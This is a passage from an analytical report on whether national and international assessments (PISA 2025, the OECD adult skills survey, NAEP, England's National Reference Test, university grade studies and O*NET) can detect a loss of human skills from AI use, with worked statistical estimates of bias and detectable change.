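The people who agree to take the test may not have the same skills as those who refuse. In the first round of the survey, in 2011–12, national response rates ranged from 45% to 75%. In 2022–23 they ranged from 27% to 73%, and only Korea exceeded 70%.

The overall US response rate was 28%. About 50% of households answered the initial questions about who lived there, 56% of the people then selected completed the interview, and 99% of those took the test. Participants received $100 for completing it.

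A check by NCES shows that the number of times interviewers try to reach people can affect the result. The 10% of US participants who responded at the first attempt scored 12 to 14 points below the final average. Those who responded at the first or second attempt scored 5 to 6 points below it, so stopping after two attempts would have made the United States appear to have lost that much skill. The average came within a point of the final figure only when NCES included everyone who had responded by the fourth attempt. Further attempts reduced this problem, but nobody knows how the people who never responded would have scored.

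Statisticians partly correct for refusals by giving more weight to participants who resemble the people missing from the sample. The OECD found that alternative weights never changed a country's average by more than 4 points. It still rated the risk of bias as "medium" in nine countries, including the United States, and "high" in Italy and Latvia. These ratings describe the likelihood of bias, not its size. Bias distorts the trend only if it changes between cycles, which it may well have done, since response rates have been falling.

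### The Polish interviewers

Poland's 31-point fall in literacy scores shows how a problem with fieldwork can resemble a loss of skill. The share of Polish adults scoring below Level 2, who can read only simple texts, rose from 18.8% to 39%, although the population had become considerably better educated. Scores fell even among younger and more educated people.

The OECD looked for people who seemed not to have made a reasonable effort: people who spent very little time on the test, people who answered many questions implausibly fast or left many blank, and educated native speakers who failed the easy opening questions. In Poland, many of these cases came from nine interviewers, who had conducted 774 interviews between them. Some of the nine had reported very many interviews in a single day, and others had not recorded interviews or collected the phone numbers needed to check them. One had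 invented seven interviews, which the survey's quality checks caught during fieldwork.

The OECD discarded the test answers from 559 of the 774 interviews and estimated those people's scores from their background information alone. It kept the other cases of apparent low effort that were not linked to particular interviewers, but warned that Poland had enough of them to affect the national average.

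*Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?* (Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś, 2026), by two researchers at Poland's Educational Research Institute, has since examined how people answered. Between the two cycles, very rapid responses rose from 0.4% to 6.2% of literacy answers and unanswered questions from 5.6% to 14.2%, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed. People who had become worse at reading might be expected to make more mistakes, so this pattern looks more like people giving up or hurrying. But people also skip questions they find too difficult, so it does not prove that their skills were intact.

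Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś also compared interviewers working in the same locality, whose participants should have had similar skills. Differences between interviewers accounted for 15% to 18% of the variation in scores, with a standard deviation of 15 to 22 points. If 100 interviewers each tested an equal share of a country's sample, a standard deviation of 20 points between interviewers would alone give the national average a standard error of 2 points (20 ÷ √100). They could not fully separate the effects of careless interviewers from those of careless participants, and they do not estimate how much of Poland's decline either explains. They regard the decline as a real finding that needs careful interpretation.

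The OECD found similar clusters of low effort in Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand, the Slovak Republic and Spain. Three of the four countries with the largest falls in literacy are among the six with this problem. Korea, the fourth, did not have it, and Spain had it without a significant fall in literacy, so poor fieldwork cannot explain the whole pattern.

Low effort would be especially hard to interpret in a study of AI. In two of the three online experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had just used AI skipped more questions once they had to work without it. If years of using AI made people less willing to persist with a difficult text, the decline in their scores would look much like Poland's. The tablet records how long people take and what they do on the screen, which would help researchers distinguish skipped questions from mistakes, but would not show whether people skipped a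 question because of AI, a careless interviewer or a lack of interest in the survey.

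## The PISA tests of 15-year-olds

The OECD also tests schoolchildren in reading, mathematics and science through the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). The latest round, in 2025, is the first large supervised test since chatbots became common that also asked participants how they use AI. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part (OECD, 2026), and the results came out on September 8, 2026.

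### A test without AI, and four questions about it

Students take the two-hour test on a computer at school, under supervision, so it measures their unaided skill. They don't prepare for it, and the results don't affect their grades. In England they took it between February and May 2025, according to the national report, the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment's *PISA 2025* (2026). By then, ChatGPT had been available for a little over two years. Most of these students were born in 2009 and had learned to read long before its release. If they scored lower than earlier 15-year-olds, it could therefore be because they never acquired some skills or because they lost them.

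The questionnaire asked how often students used AI chatbots for four purposes: to summarize a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft text for a writing assignment, and "to help me learn". The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results, reports that 14% of students in OECD countries never or almost never used AI for any of these, while about one in five used it almost every day. Andreas Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, reports in *PISA 2025* that 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

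These questions cover how often students use AI and what they use it for. But the answers depend on students' memory and honesty, and "to help me learn" could mean anything from asking for a hint to copying a solution. In the Turkish mathematics trial, that difference determined whether students lost any skill.

### Reading is falling faster, but mathematics is not

Between 2022 and 2025, the average score across 35 OECD countries fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The 3-point fall in science was not statistically significant. The OECD estimates that students of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, though the figure varies between countries.

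The pandemic delayed the previous round from 2021 to 2022, so it took place four years after the 2018 tests and three years before the 2025 tests. The table below therefore gives the average change per year, calculated from the OECD's rounded figures.

| Subject | 2015–18 | 2018–22 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.0 | −2.8 | −4.7 |
| Mathematics | +1.0 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Science | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

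If AI were the main cause of falling scores, the decline should have sped up after 2022. In mathematics it slowed slightly. It did speed up in reading, the subject closest to the summarizing and essay drafting that students ask chatbots to do, but reading scores had already begun to fall faster before chatbots existed.

The average reading score fell by 14 points in the three years to 2025, 6 more than the roughly 8 points expected at the 2018–22 rate. AI would have lowered the average by 6 points if it had reduced the scores of 30% of students by 0.2 standard deviations each. An AI effect of a plausible size could therefore explain the faster decline, but so could many other causes.

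### How small a change PISA can detect

PISA, like the adult survey, has a linking error. The full technical report was still forthcoming when the results appeared, according to the OECD's *Reader's guide*, but the results allow a rough estimate of the error. Average science scores in the 35 OECD countries have fallen by 5 points since 2018, and the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment reports that this change was not significant. For a 5-point change not to be significant, its standard error must be at least about 2.5 points (5 ÷ 1.96). An average of 35 national samples has very little sampling error, so nearly all of that standard error must be linking error.

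The results for individual countries suggest a similar figure. Of the 74 countries and economies whose results the OECD could compare with 2022, 42 had a statistically significant fall in reading and 38 in mathematics. If the significant falls were also the largest, the smallest significant fall was 8 points in reading and 9 in mathematics. Scotland's 5-point fall in reading, from 493 to 488, was not significant, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*.

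A threshold of between 8 and 9 points is what one would expect if each national average had a standard error of 2.5 points and the linking error were also about 2.5:

**standard error of the change = √(2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) = 4.3 points**

**threshold for significance = 1.96 × 4.3 = 8.5 points**

**smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 4.3 = about 12 points**

The smallest detectable change in the 35-country average, which has almost no sampling error, is about 7 points. These figures are estimates, and the true ones will differ by subject and country.

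Twelve points is about 0.12 standard deviations in PISA, whereas the 10 points that the adult survey can detect in literacy are about 0.2. PISA also tests a group that uses AI heavily, so non-users dilute any effect on the average less. If AI had lowered the scores of 46% of students by 20 points each, the size of the loss in the Turkish trial, the average would have fallen by about 9 points. PISA would very probably detect that in the OECD average, but could easily miss it in a single country.

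A change in the rate of decline is harder to detect because it involves two comparisons, each with its own linking error. If both linking errors were about 2.5 points, a difference as large as the 1.9 points a year in reading would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

A few countries have a further problem with their samples. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that too few US schools took part for the OECD to rule out bias or determine the direction of any bias.

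### Students who use AI tend to score lower

Students who use AI to summarize texts, do preliminary research or draft assignments score lower in science than those who don't. Schleicher puts the average gap at around 20 points, or about a year of schooling. Students who draft with AI at least weekly score 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, though both countries missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards. In Thailand and Macao, students who draft with AI that often score 24 and 21 points higher, respectively.

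After allowing for family background, the OECD finds that students who use AI weekly "to help me learn" score about the same as those who never use it this way. Students who use it almost every day score lower, as do those who use it twice a month or less.

A gap of 20 points could arise even if AI had no effect on anyone's skills. Suppose that the stronger half of students average 560 points and the weaker half 400, and that 35% of the stronger half and 47% of the weaker half draft their essays with AI. The average scores are then:

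**users: (0.35 × 560 + 0.47 × 400) ÷ 0.82 = 468**

**non-users: (0.65 × 560 + 0.53 × 400) ÷ 1.18 = 488**

Non-users may be 20 points ahead only because students who find schoolwork difficult are somewhat more likely to ask AI for help, a possibility Schleicher mentions. Testing this would require knowing how well students were doing before they started using AI, but PISA tests each student only once. Adjusting for family background can't replace that earlier measure. Frequent users tend to come from better-off families, whose children usually score higher, so wealth can't explain why frequent users do worse.

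Scores among students who use AI suggest that much of the gap comes from existing differences between users and non-users. Students who summarize texts with AI at most twice a year score below non-users in science, though such rare use is very unlikely to have lowered their scores. They also score below students who do it between once a month and twice a week. If AI use were causing the gap, the students who use it least should score closest to non-users.

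Differences between students can also make AI look better than it is. Weekly users report some of the highest motivation to learn, which may be why those who use AI to help them learn keep up with non-users. Students who often use AI for learning score slightly higher than non-users if their teachers have them assess AI output. But advantaged students are more likely to have such lessons, and the OECD finds no average association between these lessons and scores after adjusting for student and school backgrounds.

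These associations could therefore appear whether AI harms learning, helps it or does nothing.

### Did scores fall most where students use AI most?

Comparing countries avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't matter which students within a country use AI. The OECD plots each country's average science score against its students' use of AI, and countries with heavier use tend to score lower. But countries differed long before chatbots existed, so changes in scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Almost no students had a chatbot at the time of the 2022 test, so a country's AI use in 2025 roughly equals the increase since then.

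Schleicher lists ten countries and economies where more than 40% of students draft assignments with AI at least weekly. Nine have comparable reading scores from 2022:

| Country or economy | Change in reading, 2022–25 |
|---|---|
| Philippines | +20 |
| Türkiye | +16 |
| United Arab Emirates | +15 |
| Thailand | +13 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5 |
| Mongolia | −4 |
| Singapore | −8 |
| Ukrainian regions | −8 |
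| Macao | −9 |
| Average of the nine | +4 |
| OECD average | −14 |

None of the nine fell as much as the OECD average. In Japan and Estonia, where students use AI less for schoolwork, reading scores fell by 13 and 12 points.

This is hard to reconcile with AI being the main cause of the decline. It does not show that AI is harmless, since several of the nine are low-scoring countries that are catching up for other reasons and might have improved more without AI. A fairer test would compare countries with similar incomes and earlier trends. Even so, Singapore and Macao are rich, high-scoring and heavy users of AI, and their reading scores fell less than those of most OECD countries.

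### What else could have lowered reading scores

Reading scores have been falling since long before ChatGPT. They fell from a high of 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). The type of question that students struggle with also points to an earlier cause. The OECD found that between 2018 and 2022 students lost the most ground on long texts and on questions that require them to evaluate and combine information, which are the tasks where people who let chatbots read for them might be expected to do worse. Over the longer period to 2025, the decline was more even across types of question, although long texts remained a particular difficulty.

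Some of the decline began in primary school. Another international test, the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS), tests mainly 9- and 10-year-olds. Schleicher compares its 2016 and 2021 results with PISA and concludes that earlier falls in PIRLS foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading. Children who took PIRLS in 2016 were about the right age for PISA in 2022, so the comparison is good evidence about the decline before AI. It is weaker evidence about the latest decline, because the students who took PISA in 2025 were 9 or 10 in about 2019, between the two PIRLS rounds, and so no PIRLS score shows how well they read before they had chatbots.

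The same students were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began. The OECD found no simple relationship between how long schools were closed and how much reading scores later fell. If the closures had caused the decline, scores should have fallen most where schools were closed longest. Between February and June 2020, Sweden had no closures, while Colombia closed its schools for about 20 weeks and Costa Rica for about as long. Between 2022 and 2025, Sweden's reading score fell by 21 points and Colombia's by 9, while Costa Rica's did not change significantly.

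The pandemic may have had slower effects, though. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of fourth-graders in OECD countries who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% to 14.8%. Several years of patchy attendance could lower scores long after schools reopened.

#### Screens and homework

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told reporters that more screen time and less reading for pleasure had coincided with weaker results, Internazionale reports. Screen time may help to explain the long decline, but total screen time can't easily explain why the decline sped up, because the OECD found that students in 2025 spent slightly less time on digital devices than students in 2022, both in and out of school. However, the share of students who browse social networks for more than an hour a day rose by almost six percentage points, according to Schleicher. If screens caused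 the faster decline, this shift toward social media is the likely reason.

Students also reported doing about 1.4 hours of homework a day, 11% less than in 2022. This drop could be an effect of AI rather than an alternative explanation. Students may be using AI to finish sooner, as *Faster Completion, Less Learning* inferred, and teachers may set less homework if they expect a chatbot to do it. Or students may be less willing to do homework. The questionnaire records how long students spend on homework but not the reasons, so researchers who adjust for homework time might remove part of the AI effect they are looking for.

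#### Less effort, or less care

As with the Polish adults, part of the fall could reflect lower effort rather than weaker reading. In most countries, students said they put less effort into PISA in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. Schleicher reports that "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. According to the OECD, the share of hasty readers also rose from almost 7% to 11% on a separate set of short, simple sentences at the start of the reading test.

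The OECD checked for tiredness and disengagement in three ways. It first compared students randomly assigned to take the reading test in the first hour with those assigned to take it in the second. The second group scored more than 10 points lower on average, but it had also scored lower in earlier rounds. A decline in stamina should have widened the gap, but in most cases scores fell more since 2018 among students who took reading first.

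The second check used science questions that appeared at different points in the test for different students. Students did slightly worse on the same questions when the questions came later, but scores had not fallen more in countries where this effect was stronger. The third check was for students who gave the same answer to contradictory statements, such as strongly agreeing both that they feel lonely at school and that they make friends easily. This was somewhat less common in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

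General tiredness or indifference is therefore an unlikely explanation. But students may have become less patient with reading in particular. Reading scores fell more in the later sections of the test than in the early ones, and students reached more of the questions but gave more hasty answers.

Judging by the experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI could produce a pattern like this, but so could social media, which Schleicher considers a possible cause. The figures for hasty reading compare 2018 with 2025, and more than half of that period came before ChatGPT. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much of the increase came after 2022 and whether it was larger among students who use AI heavily.

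#### The larger fall among advantaged students

Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged quarter of students and by only 4 among the most disadvantaged, according to the OECD. Mathematics and science show the same pattern. This is the finding in PISA that best fits an effect of AI, because advantaged students use AI for schoolwork more often.

The timing also fits. The reading gap between the two groups was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025. It narrowed by 16 points after 2022, so it must have widened by about 5 between 2018 and 2022. An existing trend therefore can't explain the narrowing.

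But AI would need a very large effect to account for the whole 16-point narrowing of the gap. Suppose that 60% of advantaged students and 40% of disadvantaged ones rely heavily on AI. AI would then have to lower each heavy user's score by 80 points (16 ÷ 0.2), or about four years of schooling. Even if the shares were 70% and 30%, the loss would have to be 40 points, twice the loss in the Turkish trial. AI could account for a few of the 16 points, but probably not most of them.

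Recovery from the pandemic is another possible explanation. The gap widened over the period when schools closed, and disadvantaged students may since have made up some of their losses, which would partly offset whatever was lowering everyone's scores. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* suggests that upper-middle-class parents have less free time to support their children. That explanation fits the international results less well, because the OECD found that family support had declined especially among disadvantaged students since 2022.

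The OECD concludes that many small causes probably combined to lower scores. It reports that changes in the mix of students do not explain the overall decline, and that faults in the test are unlikely to explain it. The fall in reading is therefore probably real. AI may have contributed to it, but the results do not show that it did.

### The next results

Some of the 2025 data has not been published yet. England's second volume, which will summarize the questionnaire answers, is due in December 2026. In May 2027 the OECD will publish its full analysis of a new test, Learning in the Digital World, in which students solve problems with computational tools and can use feedback and learning resources. The test therefore measures how well students learn with help as well as what they already know. The 2025 round was the test's first, so it can't show whether students have become better or worse.

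PISA ran every three years until 2025, apart from the pandemic delay, and has moved to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive, so the next test will be in 2029. If the results again take about 16 months, they will be published in 2030, and a loss of skill that began just after the 2025 test could go undetected in PISA for five years.

The 2029 test should still be more informative about AI than the last one. Most students who take it were about nine when ChatGPT appeared, so they will have had chatbots throughout secondary school. If the OECD keeps to its usual rotation, described in *What is PISA*, reading will be the main subject and will be tested in the most detail. If the questionnaire repeats the four questions about AI, researchers will be able to check for the first time whether reading scores fell most in the countries where students' use of AI grew most since 2025.

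## Frequent national tests and the gap between coursework and supervised exams

Two national school tests are held more often than PISA. The United States tests reading and mathematics every two years, and England tests a sample of 15- and 16-year-olds every year. Frequent testing gives results sooner and helps to date a change, but the results are more precise only if researchers can combine several rounds.

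### The US National Assessment of Educational Progress

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests large samples of American schoolchildren under supervision, so it measures unaided skill. Its main tests are in grades 4 and 8. Between 2022 and 2024, average reading scores fell by 2 points in both grades, while mathematics scores rose by 2 points in grade 4 and did not change significantly in grade 8. The falls in reading were statistically significant, so their standard error was about 1 point or less. The smallest change that NAEP can reliably detect is therefore about 3 points, or less than 0.1 standard deviations (SD), compared with about 0.12 SD for a single country in PISA.

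NAEP also has a separate long-term series. NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) reports that 9-year-olds' scores improved in both subjects between 2022 and 2025, and that 13-year-olds' scores did not change.

Neither result suggests harm from AI, but children of these ages may use it too little for harm to show. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found faster work on problems AI can easily do, mostly among older students. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems, relative to interactive graph problems, fell by 31% in high school and 27% in college, but by only 9% in middle school and not detectably in grade 5. NAEP's tests of older students would be more informative, but the government has cut back the NAEP schedule. Sean Reardon, an education professor at Stanford, told Education Week (2025) that the cuts would limit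 what is known about high school students.

NCES says the next main NAEP results, from tests in early 2026, are due in early 2027. They will be hard to compare with earlier results because both the content of the tests and the way they are delivered are changing. According to an NCES filing, the 2026 round is the first to use new frameworks, which set out what the reading and mathematics tests cover. NCES is studying whether the new frameworks and devices affect scores, which is one reason the results will take about a year.

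Staff cuts add to the uncertainty. Michigan Public (2025) reports that cuts at the Education Department left only two senior staff assigned to NAEP, and that the department then approved at least eight new posts. NCES has since added six people. According to The Hechinger Report, the post of statistics chief was vacant from March to July 2025, which delayed the results of a national science test. Reardon worried more that NCES no longer had the expertise to keep the core tests rigorous and consistent. An error in linking the 2026 test to earlier ones could easily be as large as the effect of AI.

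NAEP's average scores also don't show how much students in different states or schools use AI.

### England's National Reference Test

England designed its National Reference Test to detect changes in standards from year to year. *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) reports that 6,757 students took the English test and 6,899 the mathematics test between February 20 and March 9, 2026. The results came out on August 20, less than six months after testing ended. The test reuses questions, which keeps successive editions closely comparable. Half of the English marks are for a piece of extended writing, which people often hand over to AI and which neither PISA nor the Survey of Adult Skills tests.

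The results show the percentage of students who reach the standard needed for a particular grade in the 2017 GCSEs, England's national exams. Grade 4 is a standard pass, and grade 7 corresponds to the old grade A.

| Year | English, grade 4 or above | Mathematics, grade 4 or above | Mathematics, grade 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 19.9 |
| 2020 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 24.4 |
| 2022 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 21.2 |
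| 2024 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 22.3 |
| 2026 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 23.9 |

The *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026), from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, finds no clear, sustained change in English. The decline in English since 2017 is statistically significant at grade 4, but it happened before 2023. The students who took the 2026 test were about 12 when ChatGPT appeared, so they had chatbots for most of secondary school. Yet they did about as well as the students of 2022, and a higher share reached grade 7 in mathematics.

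The 95% confidence intervals for English at grade 4 are 1.7 percentage points either side of the estimate in 2022 and 1.5 in 2026. Dividing by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.87 and 0.77, so:

**standard error of the change = √(0.87² + 0.77²) = 1.16 percentage points**

**smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 1.16 = 3.2 percentage points**

If scores follow a bell curve, that is a fall of about 0.09 SD in average skill. If 30% of students lost 0.2 SD, the share reaching grade 4 would fall by about 2.2 percentage points, which a comparison of two years would probably miss.

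Yearly testing helps because researchers can average several years. The smallest detectable change between the 2020–22 and 2024–26 averages is about 2 points, so the same loss would probably show up. The averages are 67.2% and 66.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. This calculation treats the errors in each year as independent, which is slightly optimistic. In 2026, for example, the test's designers stopped using two English questions to link the years, one because the marking standard had changed and the other because recent news may have influenced the answers.

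The published results don't measure AI use. Recovery from the pandemic could also have offset a loss of skill, since the 2022 students had missed a good deal of school. Even so, the results make a large loss in English or mathematics unlikely.

### Conscripts and college applicants

Denmark, Finland and Norway have given ability tests to young men at conscription for decades, at times to nearly every man of the right age. Testing so many people almost eliminates sampling error. If a country tests 25,000 men a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the smallest detectable change between two years is about 0.4 points, or 0.025 SD.

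But conscription tests mostly measure general reasoning, which Cash and colleagues suspect is harder to erode than particular skills. Scores were also falling long before chatbots. In Norway the decline began with men born in the mid-1970s, and Danish and Finnish scores peaked in the late 1990s. Publication can also be slow. A well-known 2018 analysis covered Norwegian men born up to 1991, the youngest of whom had taken the test almost a decade earlier. The data don't record AI use, and who gets tested has changed. Sweden, which once tested almost all young men, suspended conscription from 2010 to 2017, and Norway now drafts women and uses a questionnaire to decide whom to test.

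Average scores on the SAT and ACT, the US college admission tests, come out every year and cover well over a million students. They are weaker evidence because students, colleges and states decide who takes the tests. When the pandemic closed test centers and many colleges stopped requiring scores, the number of SAT takers fell from about 2.2 million in the class of 2020 to 1.5 million in the class of 2021. The average SAT score rose from 1051 to 1060, even though schooling had just been disrupted more than at any time in decades. It fell back to 1050 the next year as more students took the test.

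Both tests have also changed. In 2024 the SAT in the United States became a shorter, digital test with much briefer reading passages, and in 2025 the ACT began to introduce a shorter version with an optional science section. If students lost the patience to read long texts, the new SAT might not detect it.

### Why homework and exam marks should come apart

Schools and universities produce marks every few weeks. Supervised exams measure unaided skill, but homework marks measure assisted performance if students use AI at home. If students let AI do their homework, homework marks should rise and predict exam marks less well. The usual measure of this is the correlation between the two marks, which is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if students with higher homework marks tend to do worse in exams.

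Suppose that five students get the following marks:

| Student | Homework without AI | Exam | Homework if A and B use AI | Exam if A and B also learn less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 95 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 95 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 75 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 87 | 66 |

Without AI, the correlation between homework and exam marks is 0.78. If A and B use AI to do their homework, the homework average rises from 75 to 87 and the correlation falls to −0.52, even if everyone's exam marks stay the same. If A and B also learn less and lose 10 exam points each, the correlation falls only a little further, to −0.61.

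Nearly all of the fall in the correlation therefore comes from AI replacing the students' work. The gap between coursework and exams can show this substitution within a term. It is evidence of lost skill only if marks also fall in exams of the same difficulty taken by similar students.

### Signs of substitution since 2022

A programming course at Purdue University shows how quickly the relationship can change. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, scored students' homework for signs of AI use, such as programming features the course had not taught and large blocks of code that appeared within minutes. They studied the spring terms of 2020 and 2022 to 2026, which all had the same instructor and similar exams. The correlation between this score and supervised exam results was 0.16 in 2020, close to zero in 2022 and 2023, −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026.

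Staff reviewed the 2026 homework and concluded that 267 of 584 students had used AI. Those students averaged 62% in the exams, against 74% for the others. But the same pattern would appear if weaker students were simply more likely to use AI. The correlation between signs of AI use and exam results could not have been strongly negative in the early years, because very few students then showed any such signs. It also does not show how well homework marks predict exam results.

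Studies of whole universities have used final grades, which usually combine coursework and exams. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analyzed 507,076 enrollments in 319 courses at a Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one with none. The increase was concentrated in courses that gave homework more weight, which suggests that AI was doing the work, since more learning should also have raised grades in courses that relied on exams. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) found that grades at an Israeli university rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 more in courses with substantial take-home work than in courses with almost none.

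*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that followed 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025, found no clear effect. It ruled out an average grade increase of more than 0.11 on a 4-point scale in courses that relied on unsupervised work, compared with courses that didn't. Scores on tests taken before college predicted grades about as well as they used to. Instructors may have limited the effect by returning to supervised assessment after the pandemic. The study's archive of course outlines also leaves out some of the largest programs, including computer science, where heavy AI use might be expected. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues argue that the three studies differ less on the size of the effect than on whether it is large enough to matter.

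#### Large gaps with other explanations

In spring 2026, the 59 students who completed an economics course at Brown University averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final, an unusually large gap. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) calculates a correlation of only 0.06 between students' scores on the two exams. For comparison, it cites a study of about 2,000 students in 18 courses during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, in which unsupervised and supervised exam scores had a correlation of 0.59.

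Topaz and Bahl simulated classes with innocent explanations, such as more anxious students or a harder final, and the correlation was usually between 0.4 and 0.7. But they point out that the correlation could also have disappeared because the final tested different knowledge, so the marks alone can't prove that anyone used AI.

The gap between coursework and supervised exam marks can depend strongly on what the exam tests. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) reports homework averages of 91 to 99.8 and supervised final averages of 49 to 79 in three mathematics courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. In linear algebra, the gap was 20 to 37 points in the spring, when the final mainly tested computation, and 42 to 50 points in the fall, when it tested concepts. Homework averages were high in both terms, so most of the increase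 came from lower marks on a different kind of final.

The correlations between homework and final marks ranged from −0.18 to 0.55. Most classes had only 25 to 30 students, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. Homework marks were also so close to 100 that they varied little, which limits how well they can predict final marks. All the data come from 2025, so the gap between homework and final marks can't be compared with earlier years.

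The gap between coursework and supervised exam marks was already large when AI was still a minor source of help. *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) reports averages of 87% on homework, 83% on online exams and 54% on campus exams. When problems from the online exams reappeared on the final, students scored 39 points lower on them. On average, students reported their internet use during homework as 50% and their AI use as 17%. A baseline from before 2022 is essential because websites with worked solutions had already made unsupervised marks less reliable.

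### When exam results fall too

Hausman and colleagues looked for a later loss of skill by comparing second-year students who had taken their first-year courses before ChatGPT's release with those who had taken them after. The post-ChatGPT group scored 9 points lower in courses with supervised assessment, but the gap shrank to about half a point and was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between the courses.

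*Faster Completion, Less Learning* found stronger evidence in a mathematics placement test that more than 400 US colleges use. Some students take it under supervision and others don't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If 60% of students had previously answered a problem correctly, these changes would take the share to about 53% with supervision and 74% without. It is hard to explain why the results moved in opposite directions by a change in the problems or a general decline in ability. But the supervised estimate rests on 6,698 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Four of the five researchers also work for the company that owns the test.

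The largest loss by far was reported in secondary schools in a Chinese county. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combined 30 months of marks for 26,811 students with a survey of when each had started using AI. Six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework exceptionally fast with high marks, while users who spent as long on it as non-users lost little.

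Exam scores fell by 1.4 SD of students' average marks across all subjects, or about 0.7 SD in a typical single subject, which is more than three times the loss in the Turkish trial. The estimate would be too high if students tended to start using AI just as they were losing interest in school. Students also reported their own start dates, though teachers asked them to check the registration dates on their accounts.

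A loss of this size would be obvious in England's yearly test. If just 30% of English students had lost 0.7 SD in mathematics since 2022, the share reaching grade 4 would have fallen from 71.6% to about 64%, but it was still 71.6% in 2026. Either far fewer than 30% of English students use AI in this way, or something else has offset their losses, or the Chinese estimate is too high.

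## Occupational databases and surveys of what workers do

School tests do not cover the skills that people learn and use at work, such as preparing a tax return. Governments collect a lot of data on which skills jobs require and how often people use them, but these figures don't measure how well anyone would do without AI. A fall in the figures may mean that workers are getting less practice, which could lead to a loss of skill later, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill yet.

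### How O*NET describes a job

The most detailed source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. It lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the knowledge, skills and abilities required. *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025) explains that these ratings come from two groups. Workers fill in questionnaires about their tasks, working conditions and the knowledge they need, because they know the job best. Eight trained analysts then use information about the occupation to rate how important each of 52 abilities is and what level the job requires. They rate skills in a similar way. One reason for using analysts is that workers might exaggerate the skill their jobs demand in the hope of better pay or more training.

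O*NET doesn't test workers, so a high rating for mathematical reasoning means that the job requires it, not that the people in the job are good at it. Figures from a related Bureau of Labor Statistics survey also show what workers need for critical tasks, "not the capabilities of individual workers" (*Occupational Requirements Survey*, 2026). A US law requires the government to publish "skill trends by occupation and industry", and O*NET (2024) describes the database as the main way of collecting skills information across all occupations, but any trends in it are trends in what jobs require.

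The database is also slow to change, because O*NET surveys only some occupations each year. O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists between 78 and 101 updates a year from 2022 to 2025, or 87 on average. At that rate, updating all 912 occupations would take more than ten years. But according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release has new data from workers and occupational experts for 208 occupations, a rate that would cover all of them in a little over four years. O*NET updates some details, such as job titles and software, more often, but these don't show what level of skill a job requires.

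### What would change if AI took over a task

Tax preparers interview clients, calculate how much tax they owe and check returns for errors. Suppose that AI took over most of the calculations in 2026. The ratings below are invented, but the steps are O*NET's:

1. At first, nothing changes. Tax preparers were among the 78 occupations in the analysts' latest published round of ratings, from 2025. Their next turn would come around 2030 at the 2026 pace, or around 2036 at the earlier one, though O*NET could choose to survey them sooner.
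2. When their turn comes, workers say which tasks they do, how often they do them and how important they are. The share who say that they calculate tax might fall from 95% to 40%.
3. Workers may also describe new tasks, such as checking returns prepared by AI. O*NET calls these emerging tasks, and the August 2026 release has them for 49 occupations.
4. Analysts read the new information and might lower the required level of number facility, the ability to do arithmetic quickly and correctly, from 4.0 to 3.5 on a scale that runs from 0 to 7. If they think that tax preparers need the same arithmetic to check AI's work, they might not lower it at all.
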